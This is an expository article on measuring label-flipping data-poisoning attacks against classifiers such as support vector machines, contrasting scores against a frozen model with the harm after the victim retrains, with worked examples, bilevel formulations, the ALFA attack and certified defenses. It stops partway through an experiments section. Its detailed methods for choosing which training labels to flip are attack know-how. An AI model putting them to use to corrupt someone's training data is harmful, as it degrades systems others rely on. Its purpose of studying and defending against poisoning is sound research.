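# Evaluating Data-Poisoning Attacks When the Victim Retrains

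## Poisoned labels, frozen models and retrained victims

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning system's training examples so that a model trained on them makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In one much-studied form, the attacker changes only the labels, marking some examples as belonging to the wrong class.

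The strength of a data-poisoning attack is hard to measure. The attacker has to choose the changes before the victim trains, and the obvious tool for choosing them is an existing model, trained on clean data and now frozen. But the harm is to the model the victim later trains on the poisoned data. An attack can look very damaging when scored against the frozen model and do little to the retrained one, or the reverse.

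### Training, loss and margin

In a spam filter, each training example is an email $x$ with a label $y$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. Many of the labels come from users who press a "report spam" or "not spam" button. The filter computes a score $f(x)$ for each email and sends it to the spam folder if the score is positive. The points where the score is zero form the *decision boundary*. The product $y f(x)$ is the *margin*. It is positive when the email is on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on that side.

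Supervised training searches for parameters that make the *loss* small. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find a boundary with a wide gap on either side, uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. This loss is zero for an email with a margin of 1 or more, and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. Training usually also penalises complicated functions, which is called regularisation.

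*Test error* is the share of emails not used in training that the filter puts in the wrong folder. A low training loss is a decent sign of a low test error if the labels are correct. Poisoned labels can make it a bad sign, because a filter that fits the false labels well will be wrong about real mail.

### Label flips, budgets and goals

NIST's online glossary restricts the term *label flipping* to attacks by an adversary who can change only the training labels. In the spam setting, this is someone who uses a batch of user accounts to mislabel mail. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, describe an adversary who flags every legitimate email as spam while the defender is gathering data, so that the new filter blocks legitimate mail. Relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate also significantly degrades detection, according to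 the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

Spam filters can be poisoned without flipping labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) recounts an attack on the SpamBayes filter in which the attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary mail, so that the filter later scores ordinary mail as spam. This attacker writes new emails, whereas a label flipper can only change the labels on existing ones.

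The *budget* is the number or share of training examples the attacker may change. Xiao and colleagues let each label flip have its own cost and cap the total, but they set every cost to 1 in their experiments, so the budget is the number of flips. A share is the more common unit, though Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found it a poor basis for comparing attacks.

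An *indiscriminate* attack tries to raise the victim's overall error. NIST classifies this as an "availability" attack because the aim is to make the model useless. A *targeted* attack tries to change the predictions on chosen test examples, such as one company's invoices, without affecting the rest.

An attacker who can flip a fixed number of labels can do much more against one chosen prediction than against the whole test set. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) computed worst cases for several graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of linked items. On a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML, with ten labelled nodes per class, an attacker who could flip a fifth of the labels could overturn the prediction on any single test node. But no single set of flips could overturn every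 prediction, and more than 40% of them survived in every model plotted for this comparison. An attacker targeting the whole test set has to choose one set of flips for all of it, and flips that change one prediction may not affect another.

### The timeline, and two places to measure

The *victim* is the learner whose training data the attacker taints and who then trains on it. An attack on it runs in this order:

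1. The victim, or the attacker on the victim's behalf, trains a clean model on the clean data.
2. The attacker chooses which labels to flip, within the budget. An attacker without access to the victim's model uses a *surrogate*, a stand-in of their own.
3. The flips go into the training set, which is now tainted.
4. The victim trains on the tainted set.
5. Somebody measures the new model's error on clean test data.

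The *frozen score*, measured in step 3, is the clean model's loss on the tainted data, with its parameters unchanged from step 1. A *fixed-classifier attack* chooses which labels to flip to maximize this score. The *retrained effect*, measured in step 5, is the retrained model's test error minus the clean model's test error.

These quantities differ in more than the models they involve. Suppose the clean filter gives a spam email a score of 3. With the true label $+1$, its hinge loss is zero. Flipping the label to $-1$ makes the loss $\max(0, 1+3) = 4$, so the frozen score rises by 4. But the filter still puts that email, and every other email, in the same folder as before. The frozen score measures only the disagreement between the old model and the new label. Whether that disagreement leads to an error depends on how the training in step 4 changes the filter.

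The victim may also notice the attack at step 5. NIST considers availability attacks usually detectable because they lower the standard performance figures. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* points out that the victim has already paid for the training run by then.

### Poisoning is not evasion

A frozen model would be the right one to study if the attack were *evasion*, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model that doesn't change. For example, a spammer adds unrelated words to a message until its score drops below zero. The attacker can test each altered message on the model that will classify it, or on a copy if they have no access, so fooling the frozen model is enough to show that the attack works.

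Poisoning takes away that convenience. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, make the contrast in terms of parameters: a change to the training data can shift every parameter of the model and, through them, every later prediction. A fixed-classifier attack borrows the evasion attacker's method, which is to push up the loss of a model that holds still, and applies it where the model will move. (Backdoor attacks combine the two, with tainted training data and a trigger that the attacker adds to inputs at test time. They are a separate subject.)

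### The bilevel problem

What the attacker would really like to solve is an optimisation problem with the victim's training problem inside it. Researchers call this a *bilevel problem*. For label flips, in close to the notation of Xiao and colleagues, let $z_i = 1$ if the attacker flips label $i$ and $z_i = 0$ if not, so that the tainted label is $y_i' = y_i(1 - 2z_i)$. Write $S'$ for the tainted training set, $T$ for the test set, $V$ for the loss and $B$ for the budget. With every flip costing 1, the problem is

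$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T} V\big(y,\, f_{S'}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad f_{S'} \in \arg\min_{f}\ \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} V\big(y_i',\, f(x_i)\big) + \|f\|^2, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \le B, \quad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The attacker chooses at most $B$ label flips so that the model that *best fits the tainted labels* does as badly as possible on correctly labelled test data. The second line is the victim's ordinary training, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of fitting the labels relative to keeping the function simple. A real attacker rarely has the victim's test set. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) instead give the attacker a separate validation set from the same source.

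The fixed-classifier version instead keeps the clean model $f_S$ throughout and maximises $\sum_i V(y_i', f_S(x_i))$. Since $f_S$ does not depend on $z$, each flip adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other flips are. The attacker computes that amount once for each training example, sorts the list and takes the top $B$. For 300 emails this takes a fraction of a second, which explains much of the method's appeal.

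The bilevel problem allows no such shortcut in general. The damage from one flip depends on which other flips accompany it, because together they determine the retrained boundary. The attacker therefore has to compare subsets of labels, and each subset needs its own training run. Xiao and colleagues tried this to find the optimal 20 flips among 300 training points, but stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ such subsets, so even at a million training runs per second, the full search would take about $2\times10^{17}$ years. Their practical alternative was ALFA, an attack that tries to anticipate the retrained boundary without enumerating subsets.

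Faster computers and better solvers have moved the limit less than one might expect. Sosnin and colleagues combined the label changes, every gradient step of training and the final test into one large optimisation problem, and gave it to a commercial solver that can prove when it has found the optimum. On 100 training points, with a linear model and a one-hour limit, the solver proved optimality only for budgets below six flips, though it still returned a valid bound on the damage for larger budgets. Their brute-force search, which retrains many candidates in parallel on a graphics processor, could check every possibility only up to about four flips. This is unsurprising, because 100 points allow about 3.9 million choices of four labels and 75 million choices of five.

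Sabanayagam and colleagues developed another exact method, this one for very wide neural networks, whose training matches that of an SVM with a particular kernel (a function that measures how similar two inputs are). They replaced the inner training problem with the equations its solution must satisfy, leaving a single-level problem with three yes-or-no variables per labelled example. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the method's practical limit at a few hundred training points.

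The same paper contains an exception that shows where the difficulty sits. An SVM's score for a test point is a weighted vote,

$$f(x_t) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, y_i'\, Q_{ti},$$

where $Q_{ti}$ is the similarity between the test point and training example $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to that example. Normally a flip changes the label $y_i'$ *and* disturbs all the weights, and the second effect is the part that calls for a training run. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that under strong enough regularisation every weight sits at its upper limit, whatever the labels are. Retraining then changes nothing except the flipped votes themselves. With two classes and one test point, the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one after another, until the sign changes. Kernel regression behaves similarly, because there too the weight on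 each label does not depend on the labels.

In these cases an exact answer takes little enough computation to be practical for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the method could still guarantee some test predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. However, the victim must be heavily regularised. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may not give the best accuracy on clean data, although they found it competitive.

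For ordinary victims, attackers use approximations. The most literal one, from Paudice and colleagues, chooses flips one at a time. It tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the model each time, keeps the flip that most worsens performance on the validation set, and repeats. Choosing 20 flips among 100 points takes 1,810 training runs, compared with about $5\times10^{20}$ to try every combination. The method can miss flips that are harmful only together, but every choice is based on a model that has actually been retrained. On the Spambase email data, flipping 20% of the labels this way multiplied a linear classifier's test error by 4.5. The method is practical for a linear classifier on 100 points, which trains almost instantly, but would be infeasible for a large neural network.

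### What "retraining" can mean

So far step 4 has been a single event, but victims retrain in different ways. Cinà and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, note that training data is used both to train new models and to update existing ones. NIST gives the example of detectors that watch for cyberattacks on industrial plant equipment, which often retrain on data from the plant's operation because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker who can imitate a faulty sensor during retraining can train the detector to ignore a later attack.

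A victim can retrain *from scratch*, discarding the old parameters, or continue *from the old weights*, adjusting the clean model, perhaps only briefly. For an SVM of the kind above, the choice hardly matters if training runs to the end, because both routes reach the regularised problem's single best function. Training a neural network can end at many different points, depending on where it starts and the order of the data. Even the exact results of Sosnin and colleagues hold for only one starting point and one data order at a time.

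The third option is to retrain *the last layer only*. A neural network's earlier layers form a *feature extractor*, which turns an input into the list of numbers that the last layer uses to decide. Goldblum and colleagues describe the common practice of taking an extractor that someone else trained on clean data, freezing it, and fitting a linear classifier on top. Many victims download the same few public extractors, so an attacker can often obtain the exact one. The frozen model is a much better guide to such a victim than usual because it matches the victim in every layer except the last, but that layer sets the decision boundary.

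## Why the frozen score and the retrained effect can disagree

Label flips don't change a frozen model's predictions, so the frozen score indicates the harm only indirectly. How well it does so depends on how the victim turns labels into predictions, and for some simple victims one can calculate this exactly.

### Four losses

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a paper first published in 2015, use a notation that keeps the two kinds of label apart. $V(a, b)$ is the loss, on labels $b$, of the model that the victim gets by training on labels $a$. The inputs are the same throughout. With $y$ for the clean labels and $z$ for the tainted ones, there are four combinations:

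| Quantity | Training labels | Evaluation labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V(y,y)$ | clean | clean | the clean model's ordinary training loss |
| $V(y,z)$ | clean | tainted | the frozen score |
| $V(z,z)$ | tainted | tainted | the victim's training loss after the attack |
| $V(z,y)$ | tainted | clean | the harm |

A fixed-classifier attack maximises $V(y,z)$, but the attacker wants a large $V(z,y)$, which has the arguments the other way round.

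Even $V(z,y)$ is a stand-in for error on future data, which is what the attacker really cares about. The attacker doesn't know the distribution of future data, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compute the harm on the training inputs with their original labels. Their $V$ also includes the regularisation penalty, which matters for the inequality below.

### Six training points

Suppose the training inputs are $x = \pm1, \pm2, \pm4$, and each label is the sign of $x$. Test points are spread uniformly between $-3$ and $3$, and their correct labels are also the sign of $x$. The victim fits a straight line through the origin, $f(x) = wx$, by least squares, and predicts the sign of $f(x)$. The best slope is

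$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{14}{42} = \frac13.$$

Any positive slope classifies every test point correctly, so the clean test error is 0%.

Now suppose the attacker can flip two labels. If an example has margin $m$ under the clean model, flipping its label raises its squared loss from $(1-m)^2$ to $(1+m)^2$, an increase of $4m$. The margins are $1/3$ at $\pm1$, $2/3$ at $\pm2$ and $4/3$ at $\pm4$. The frozen score therefore ranks the points at $\pm4$ first, and a fixed-classifier attack flips those two.

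After that attack, the victim's new slope is $2(1+2-4)/42 = -2/42$. The line now tilts the wrong way and the test error is 100%. If the attacker had flipped $\pm1$ instead, the slope would have been $10/42$ and the test error would have stayed at 0%. Here are the results for several choices of two flips:

| Flipped labels | New slope | $V(y,z)$ | $V(z,z)$ | $V(z,y)$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
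| none | 14/42 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0% |
| $\pm1$ | 10/42 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 0% |
| $\pm2$ | 6/42 | 6.67 | 5.14 | 2.86 | 0% |
| $4$ and $2$ | 2/42 | 9.33 | 5.90 | 4.76 | 0% |
| $\pm4$ | −2/42 | 12.00 | 5.90 | 7.43 | 100% |

The fixed-classifier attack could hardly do better, because the pair at $\pm4$ is the only pair that causes any test error when flipped. Flipping all four other labels, two-thirds of the training set, would give a slope of $2/42$ and a test error of 0%.

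But suppose the victim is a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test point the label of the closest training point. Test points between 0 and 1.5 take their label from the training point at 1, those between 1.5 and 3 from the point at 2, and those beyond 3 from the point at 4. No test points lie that far out, so flipping $\pm4$ gives a test error of 0%, while flipping $\pm1$ gives 50%. An attacker who used the least-squares line as a surrogate would have ranked the harmless flips above the harmful ones.

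Freezing the victim's own model wouldn't have helped this attacker. A nearest-neighbour classifier reproduces every training label exactly, so each flip adds 4 to its squared loss, and the frozen score is the same for every pair of flips. $V(z,y)$ is also the same for every pair, at 8, because it is computed only on training points, and the retrained classifier gets the flipped ones wrong whichever they are. Separating the attacks requires both retraining the classifier and evaluating it where the test data lies.

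### What retraining guarantees

One relation between these quantities does hold in general:

$$V(z,z) \le V(y,z).$$

The victim chooses the model with the lowest loss on the tainted labels. The clean model is one of the options, so the retrained model can't have a higher loss on those labels than the clean model does. In the example, flipping $\pm4$ gives a frozen score of 12, but the training loss is 5.90 after retraining. Moving the line therefore removes about half of the apparent damage.

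The inequality requires $V$ to be the quantity that the victim minimises, including any penalty. If we add a penalty of $16.8\,w^2$ to the example and flip $\pm1$, the clean slope is $14/58.8 = 0.238$ and the retrained slope is $10/58.8 = 0.170$. But 0.238 also happens to be the slope that best fits the tainted labels without the penalty, so the frozen model has a *lower* squared loss on the tainted data than the retrained one, 3.62 against 3.81. With the penalty included, the frozen model has the higher total, 4.57 against 4.30, consistent with the inequality.

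A victim that is a neural network may also not reach the minimum when it retrains. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts the labels during training and flips some in each round. The attacker's long-run objective is the clean validation loss of the final model, which depends on the entire sequence of poisoned updates, so the flips that look best against the current weights may not be best for the final model.

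For plain least squares, the size of the drop from $V(y,z)$ to $V(z,z)$ has an exact meaning. It equals the sum of squared changes in the model's predictions on the training points:

$$V(y,z) - V(z,z) = \sum_i \big(f_y(x_i) - f_z(x_i)\big)^2,$$

where $f_y$ is the clean model and $f_z$ the retrained one. Flipping $\pm4$ gives a drop of 6.10, while flipping $\pm1$ gives only 0.38. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues restate the ALFA attack as a search for labels that make this difference large, with the SVM's penalised loss in place of squared loss. ALFA therefore favours labels that the old model fits badly and a new model could fit well. This is a more sensible target than the frozen score, since false labels that no model can fit contribute little to it. It still measures how far the model moves, and a model can move a long way without making any new mistakes.

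### Who moves last

The same reasoning applies to any frozen model, whether or not it came from clean data. Write $L(f,z)$ for the loss of model $f$ on labels $z$. For every $f$ and every $z$ within the budget,

$$\min_{f'} L(f',z) \;\le\; L(f,z) \;\le\; \max_{z'} L(f,z').$$

The left side doesn't depend on $f$, and the right side doesn't depend on $z$. One can therefore take the worst $z$ on the left and the best $f$ on the right without breaking the inequality:

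$$\max_z \min_f L(f,z) \;\le\; \min_f \max_z L(f,z).$$

This is the max-min inequality, which compares the two orders in which the attacker and the victim can move. On the left side, the attacker commits to the labels and then the victim trains, as in poisoning. On the right side, the victim commits to a model and then the attacker chooses labels that the model fits badly. The right side is at least as large as the left because moving second is never a disadvantage. A fixed-classifier attack lets the attacker move second against one particular model, the clean one, so its frozen score is at least as large as the right side.

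With two flips in the six-point example, the left side is 5.90 and the right side is 6. The victim gets 6 by choosing $w = 0$, because a model that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 1 on every point, whatever the labels are. The clean model's worst case is 12. Most of the excess in the frozen score therefore comes from holding the model at $w = 1/3$, and very little comes from the turn order.

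The remaining gap of 0.10 exists because the attacker has to flip whole labels. If fractional flips were allowed, the attacker could flip one of the outer labels completely and three-quarters of the other, bringing the best slope to exactly zero, and both sides would equal 6. Convex losses like this one generally let the two sides meet once the attacker can mix choices. Neural networks offer no such assurance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, prove the max-min inequality for attacks on networks that can retrain. They also point out that, because the loss isn't convex in the weights, the problem lacks a *saddle point*, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by moving alone. Attacking a network that will retrain is then a different problem from training a network to withstand attacks. (Their attacker adds and deletes links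 in a graph. Those links are part of the network's input, so unlike label flips they can change a frozen network's predictions.)

### Why the guarantee stops at training loss

The last two sections concern loss on the *tainted* labels, but the attacker wants errors on correctly labelled test data. The table shows that the first does not determine the second. The retrained training loss is 5.90 whether the attacker flips $4$ and $2$ or flips $\pm4$, but the test error is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The retrained slopes, $2/42$ and $-2/42$, fit their respective tainted labels equally well, but the second has the wrong sign.

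$V(y,z)$ and $V(z,y)$ have no fixed order either. In the example, the frozen score of 12 is larger than the harm of 7.43. If the labels with $\pm4$ reversed had been the true ones, and the attacker had flipped them back to the sign of $x$, the frozen score would have been 7.43 and the harm 12.

It is possible to get from training loss to test loss with extra assumptions. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this for an attacker who *adds* points to the training set and a defender who removes outliers before training. Their argument has the following steps:

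1. The test loss is close to the training loss on the clean points, provided the model doesn't overfit.
2. The training loss on the clean points is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned points together, because no point has a negative loss.
3. Removing outliers doesn't discard clean points that matter much to the model.
4. The max-min inequality then bounds the worst case over all attacks by a quantity that the defender can compute.

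For an SVM that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, this gave an approximate guarantee of at most 7% test error, even when the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%.

Step 2 fails for label flips. An attacker who adds points leaves every clean example in the training set, so a model with a low total loss must also fit the clean examples reasonably well. Flipping a label removes the correctly labeled example, so the victim's training loss has no term for fitting it. With $\pm4$ flipped, the four untouched points have a loss of 4.59, which is below the total training loss of 5.90, consistent with step 2. But the points at $\pm4$ have a loss of 2.83 on their *true* labels, which brings the harm to 7.43, so the training loss after the attack is not an upper bound on the clean loss over the same inputs.

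Step 2 can also be very loose. Steinhardt and colleagues note that it is fairly tight if the model fits the poisoned data well. If it doesn't, much of the total loss may come from the poisoned points, which the victim has in effect ignored. An attack can then produce a large training loss but do hardly any harm.

The 7% guarantee also depends on a frozen component, an idealised outlier filter that knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the filter too, and the same 30% budget raised the test error to 40%. In this case, holding the filter fixed made the attack look far *weaker* than it was.

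### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

To see which flips matter after retraining, it helps to look at learners whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$f_z(t) = \sum_i h(t,i)\, z_i.$$

The weight $h(t,i)$ is the *influence* of training example $i$ on the prediction at $t$. It depends on the inputs but not on the labels. If an attacker flips label $i$ and the victim retrains, the margin at a test point $t$ with true label $y_t$ changes by

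$$-2\, y_t\, h(t,i)\, y_i.$$

The effects of several flips add up, so the prediction at $t$ becomes wrong when the flips together remove more than its original margin.

Least squares has this form. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, write the vector of influences on $t$ as

$$\alpha = X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \phi(t),$$

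where $X$ holds the features of the training examples, $\phi(t)$ the features of the test point, and $\lambda$ sets the regularisation. They compute $\alpha$ once and then reuse it for any set of labels, so they get the retrained prediction without training again. For kernel regression, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the equivalent weights $(Q + \lambda I)^{-1} Q_t$, where $Q$ contains the similarities among training examples and $Q_t$ their similarities to the test point. With a suitable kernel, the formula also describes infinitely wide neural networks trained on a regularised squared loss. Networks of finite width match it only approximately.

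In the six-point example, $h(t,i) = t x_i/42$, so flipping the label at $x_i$ removes $2|t||x_i|/42$ from the margin at $t$. The test point at 3 starts with a margin of 1. Each flip at $\pm4$ removes 0.571, so two of them push the margin below zero, to −0.143. Each flip at $\pm1$ removes 0.143, so two leave a margin of 0.714. A training point's influence and its margin under the frozen model, $|x_i|/3$, are both proportional to its distance from zero, so the frozen score and the influence rank the training points in the same order at every test point. This is why the fixed-classifier attack worked so well against this victim.

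There is a more general connection. For least squares and kernel regression, influence between training points is symmetric: example $i$ influences the prediction at $x_j$ exactly as much as example $j$ influences the prediction at $x_i$. Now flip label $i$, retrain, and add up the margin lost at every training point, measured against the clean labels. The total is

$$2\sum_j y_j\, h(x_j,i)\, y_i \;=\; 2\, y_i \sum_j h(x_i,j)\, y_j \;=\; 2\, y_i f_y(x_i),$$

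which is twice the example's margin under the frozen model. So for these learners the frozen model does contain some information about retraining. By flipping the labels with the largest frozen margins, the attacker maximises the *total* margin that the training set loses when the victim retrains.

Total margin lost on training points can still be a poor guide to test error. The total includes the margin lost at the flipped point itself, which doesn't help the attacker unless test points lie nearby. For a nearest-neighbour victim, $h(t,i)$ is 1 when $i$ is the closest training point and 0 otherwise, so each flip removes a margin of 2 at the flipped point and nothing at any other training point. The damage then depends only on how many test points have the flipped example as their nearest training point, and the frozen margin contains no information about that number.

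Most learners lie somewhere between these extremes, and one setting can move a learner from one end to the other. Consider a victim that predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, where the weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{-(t-x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}$. A small width $\sigma$ gives nearly all the weight to nearby examples. With a large one, distant examples count almost as much. On the six-point data, the test errors after retraining are:

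| Victim | Flip $\pm4$ | Flip $\pm1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 50% |
| Weighted average, $\sigma = 1$ | 0% | about 47% |
| Weighted average, $\sigma = 10$ | 100% | 0% |

An attacker who knows the training data and the type of learner, but not the width, doesn't know which labels to flip. The same contrast appears in real SVMs. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that flipping the labels of the points farthest from the boundary works rather well against linear models but not against those with a Gaussian kernel, where each training point has only local influence.

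A flip with a lot of influence can also fail because other examples outweigh it. Suppose we return to the least-squares victim and add a second copy of each of the four inner points to the training set. The clean slope is now $20/52$, and the points at $\pm4$ still have the largest frozen margins. Flipping them raises the frozen model's loss from 2.31 to 14.62, a higher frozen score than in the original example. But the retrained slope is $4/52$, which is still positive, so the test error stays at 0%. The two flips greatly reduce the margin of every test point but don't change any prediction. Since test error counts only changes of sign, four more correctly labelled examples can turn the same attack from a complete success into a complete failure.

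### When the labels change the weights

All of this relies on $h$ staying the same when the labels change. Rosenfeld and colleagues ensure this by learning their features without using the labels under attack. To classify 1s and 7s, for example, they trained the feature extractor on the other eight digits. They warn that learning features from the poisoned labels could degrade performance. A network that retrains all its layers learns its features from those labels, so its influences change when the labels do.

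In an ordinary SVM, too, a flip disturbs the weights $\alpha_j$ on all the votes, and here the effect is easier to write down. With $K$ for the kernel and $b$ for a constant offset in the score, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues treat the labels as continuous numbers and differentiate the score with respect to one of them:

$$\frac{\partial f(t)}{\partial z_i} = \alpha_i K(t,x_i) + \sum_j z_j K(t,x_j)\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial z_i} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial z_i}.$$

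The first term is the example's direct contribution, as in the influence formula. The other terms describe how retraining adjusts the rest of the model in response.

If a training example is on the correct side of the boundary with a margin above 1, its SVM weight $\alpha_i$ is zero. Its vote is therefore also zero, and removing it from the training set would change nothing. But flipping its label puts it far on the wrong side of the boundary, and the victim may give it a large weight when it retrains. One attack by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues is more likely to flip these examples because the researchers expect the new boundary to move towards them. The frozen score ranks these examples near the top even though their frozen weight is zero, so for a linear SVM the score can be a better guide than the weight, despite being cruder.

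## Choosing flips with and without the retrained boundary: support vector machines

The SVM is a convenient victim for comparing attacks designed to anticipate retraining with attacks that are not, because it trains quickly and the same training data always gives the same boundary. An experimenter can therefore retrain it after each attack and attribute any difference in test error to the choice of flips.

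### Linear and kernel machines

A linear SVM computes the score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, so its boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions. The distance from an input to the boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. Training allows some hinge loss to keep $\|w\|$ small, which widens the margin around the boundary. A few mislabelled examples therefore need not have much effect.

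Replacing the product $x\cdot x'$ with a kernel $K(x,x')$ gives a curved boundary. The most common choice is the Gaussian or *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, which falls off with distance like the weights of the weighted-average victim in the previous section. An RBF machine can bend its boundary around a small group of examples, whereas a linear machine can only shift or rotate its boundary.

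### Choosing flips from the clean boundary

Xiao and colleagues tested two rules that choose flips using only the clean SVM. *Furthest-first* flips the labels of the training examples farthest from the boundary, like a malicious labeller who mislabels easy cases on purpose. *Nearest-first* flips the labels of the closest examples, which are the hard cases a careless labeller gets wrong.

Furthest-first is almost exactly the fixed-classifier attack. Let $m$ be an example's margin under the clean SVM. Flipping its label changes its hinge loss by

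$$r(m) = \max(0,1+m) - \max(0,1-m),$$

which equals $2m$ for margins between $-1$ and 1, and $m+1$ for larger ones. Since $r$ always increases with $m$, the attacker maximises the frozen score by flipping the labels with the largest margins. The two rules differ only for an example that is far from the boundary on the *wrong* side. Furthest-first would flip it, but this would lower the frozen score, because the clean SVM already disagrees with its label.

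An earlier heuristic combined the clean boundary with some retraining. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, generated many candidate sets of flips, trained an SVM on each, and kept the set with the highest test error. According to Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, the attacker favours examples that have little or no weight in the clean SVM. The attacker also draws a random boundary and favours examples that it classifies correctly. Once flipped, the labels of these examples all fit the *reverse* of the random boundary, so they pull the retrained SVM in a common direction instead of cancelling each other out.

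Researchers still disagree about which examples matter most. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) train an SVM against a simulated attacker. They argue that an attacker who maximises the current SVM's hinge loss would target only the farthest points, and that SVMs tolerate such outliers fairly well. Their attacker instead chooses at random from the examples with the largest weights and flips their labels. The SVM then takes a gradient step on the poisoned labels before the next round.

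This is nearly the opposite of the 2011 heuristic, which favours examples with little or no weight. A large weight is an imperfect sign of a useful flip, because an ordinary SVM gives its maximum weight to training examples it misclassifies, and flipping one of those makes the label agree with the clean boundary. But Bal and colleagues' attacker chooses new flips as the SVM changes, so their rule isn't directly comparable with a single choice made before training.

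### How ALFA anticipates retraining

In the bilevel problem, the attacker seeks a large loss, which conflicts with the victim's training. ALFA instead minimises $V(z,z) - V(y,z)$, the difference introduced in the previous section. The victim's training already minimises the first term, $V(z,z)$, so the attacker can search for the labels and the new model together in a single minimisation. If the new model fits the tainted labels well and the old model fitted them badly, Xiao and colleagues expect the new model to do badly on the original labels and hence on test data.

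The combined problem still contains a yes-or-no choice for each label, so they *relax* it, allowing each label to be partly flipped. They then alternate between two easier problems:

1. Train the clean SVM and record its hinge loss on every example, once with the original label and once with the flipped label.
2. Set all the new model's losses to zero as a starting value.
3. Hold these losses fixed and choose the flips. This is a *linear program*, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear.
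4. Hold the flips fixed and train a new SVM on the tainted labels. This is a *quadratic program*, because of the squared penalty on $w$.
5. Record the new SVM's losses under both labels and return to step 3, stopping when the result no longer changes.

At the end, the attacker ranks the labels by how fully the solution flips them, then flips as many of the top-ranked labels as the budget allows. In the experiments, the whole procedure usually took 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 training examples.

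Let $m_i$ be example $i$'s margin under the clean SVM and $m_i'$ its margin under the new one, both measured against the original label. Working through the hinge losses shows that flipping label $i$ lowers the objective in step 3 by an amount proportional to

$$r(m_i) - r(m_i').$$

The linear program therefore flips the labels whose margins have fallen most between the old model and the new one. The first round has no new model yet, so its losses are all set to zero, the second term disappears, and the score is $r(m_i)$. ALFA's first choice of flips is therefore exactly the fixed-classifier attack, which is furthest-first restricted to examples on the correct side. ALFA anticipates retraining only in the later rounds.

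No real SVM could produce the starting losses, because an example's hinge losses under its two labels always add up to at least 2. But a model that outputs zero everywhere would give the same ranking, since $r(0)=0$. The first round is therefore in effect based on the assumption that retraining will erase everything the victim has learned, equally for every example, and later rounds replace this assumption with an actual trained model.

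A small example shows how this can change the flips. Suppose the training inputs are $\pm3$, $\pm4$ and $\pm5$, with each label the sign of $x$, and the attacker can flip three labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the victim fit $f(x)=wx+b$ by plain least squares. For squared loss, the score for flipping a label is four times the fall in its margin. The clean line is $f(x)=0.24x$, so the first round picks the points at 5 and $-5$ and one of the two at $\pm4$, say the one at 4. Retraining on those flips gives $f(x)=-0.04x-0.33$, and the margins are:

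| Input | Clean margin | Margin after retraining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.53 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.49 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.72 | −0.45 | 1.17 |
| −5 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| −4 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| −3 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The three largest falls are now at 5, 4 and 3, so the second round swaps $-5$ for 3. Retraining shows that flips on the positive side reinforce each other by lowering the whole line, while the flip at $-5$ counteracts this. After the swap every label is $-1$, the retrained line is flat at $-1$, and further rounds change nothing.

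The swap improves ALFA's objective and raises the loss on the original labels from 8.75 to 12. But both retrained lines are negative everywhere between $-5$ and 5, so the error on evenly spread test points in that range is 50% either way.

### Twenty flips among 100 points

Xiao and colleagues first tried the attacks on two artificial datasets in two dimensions, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. They flipped 20 of 100 training labels, retrained the SVM and measured its error on 800 test points:

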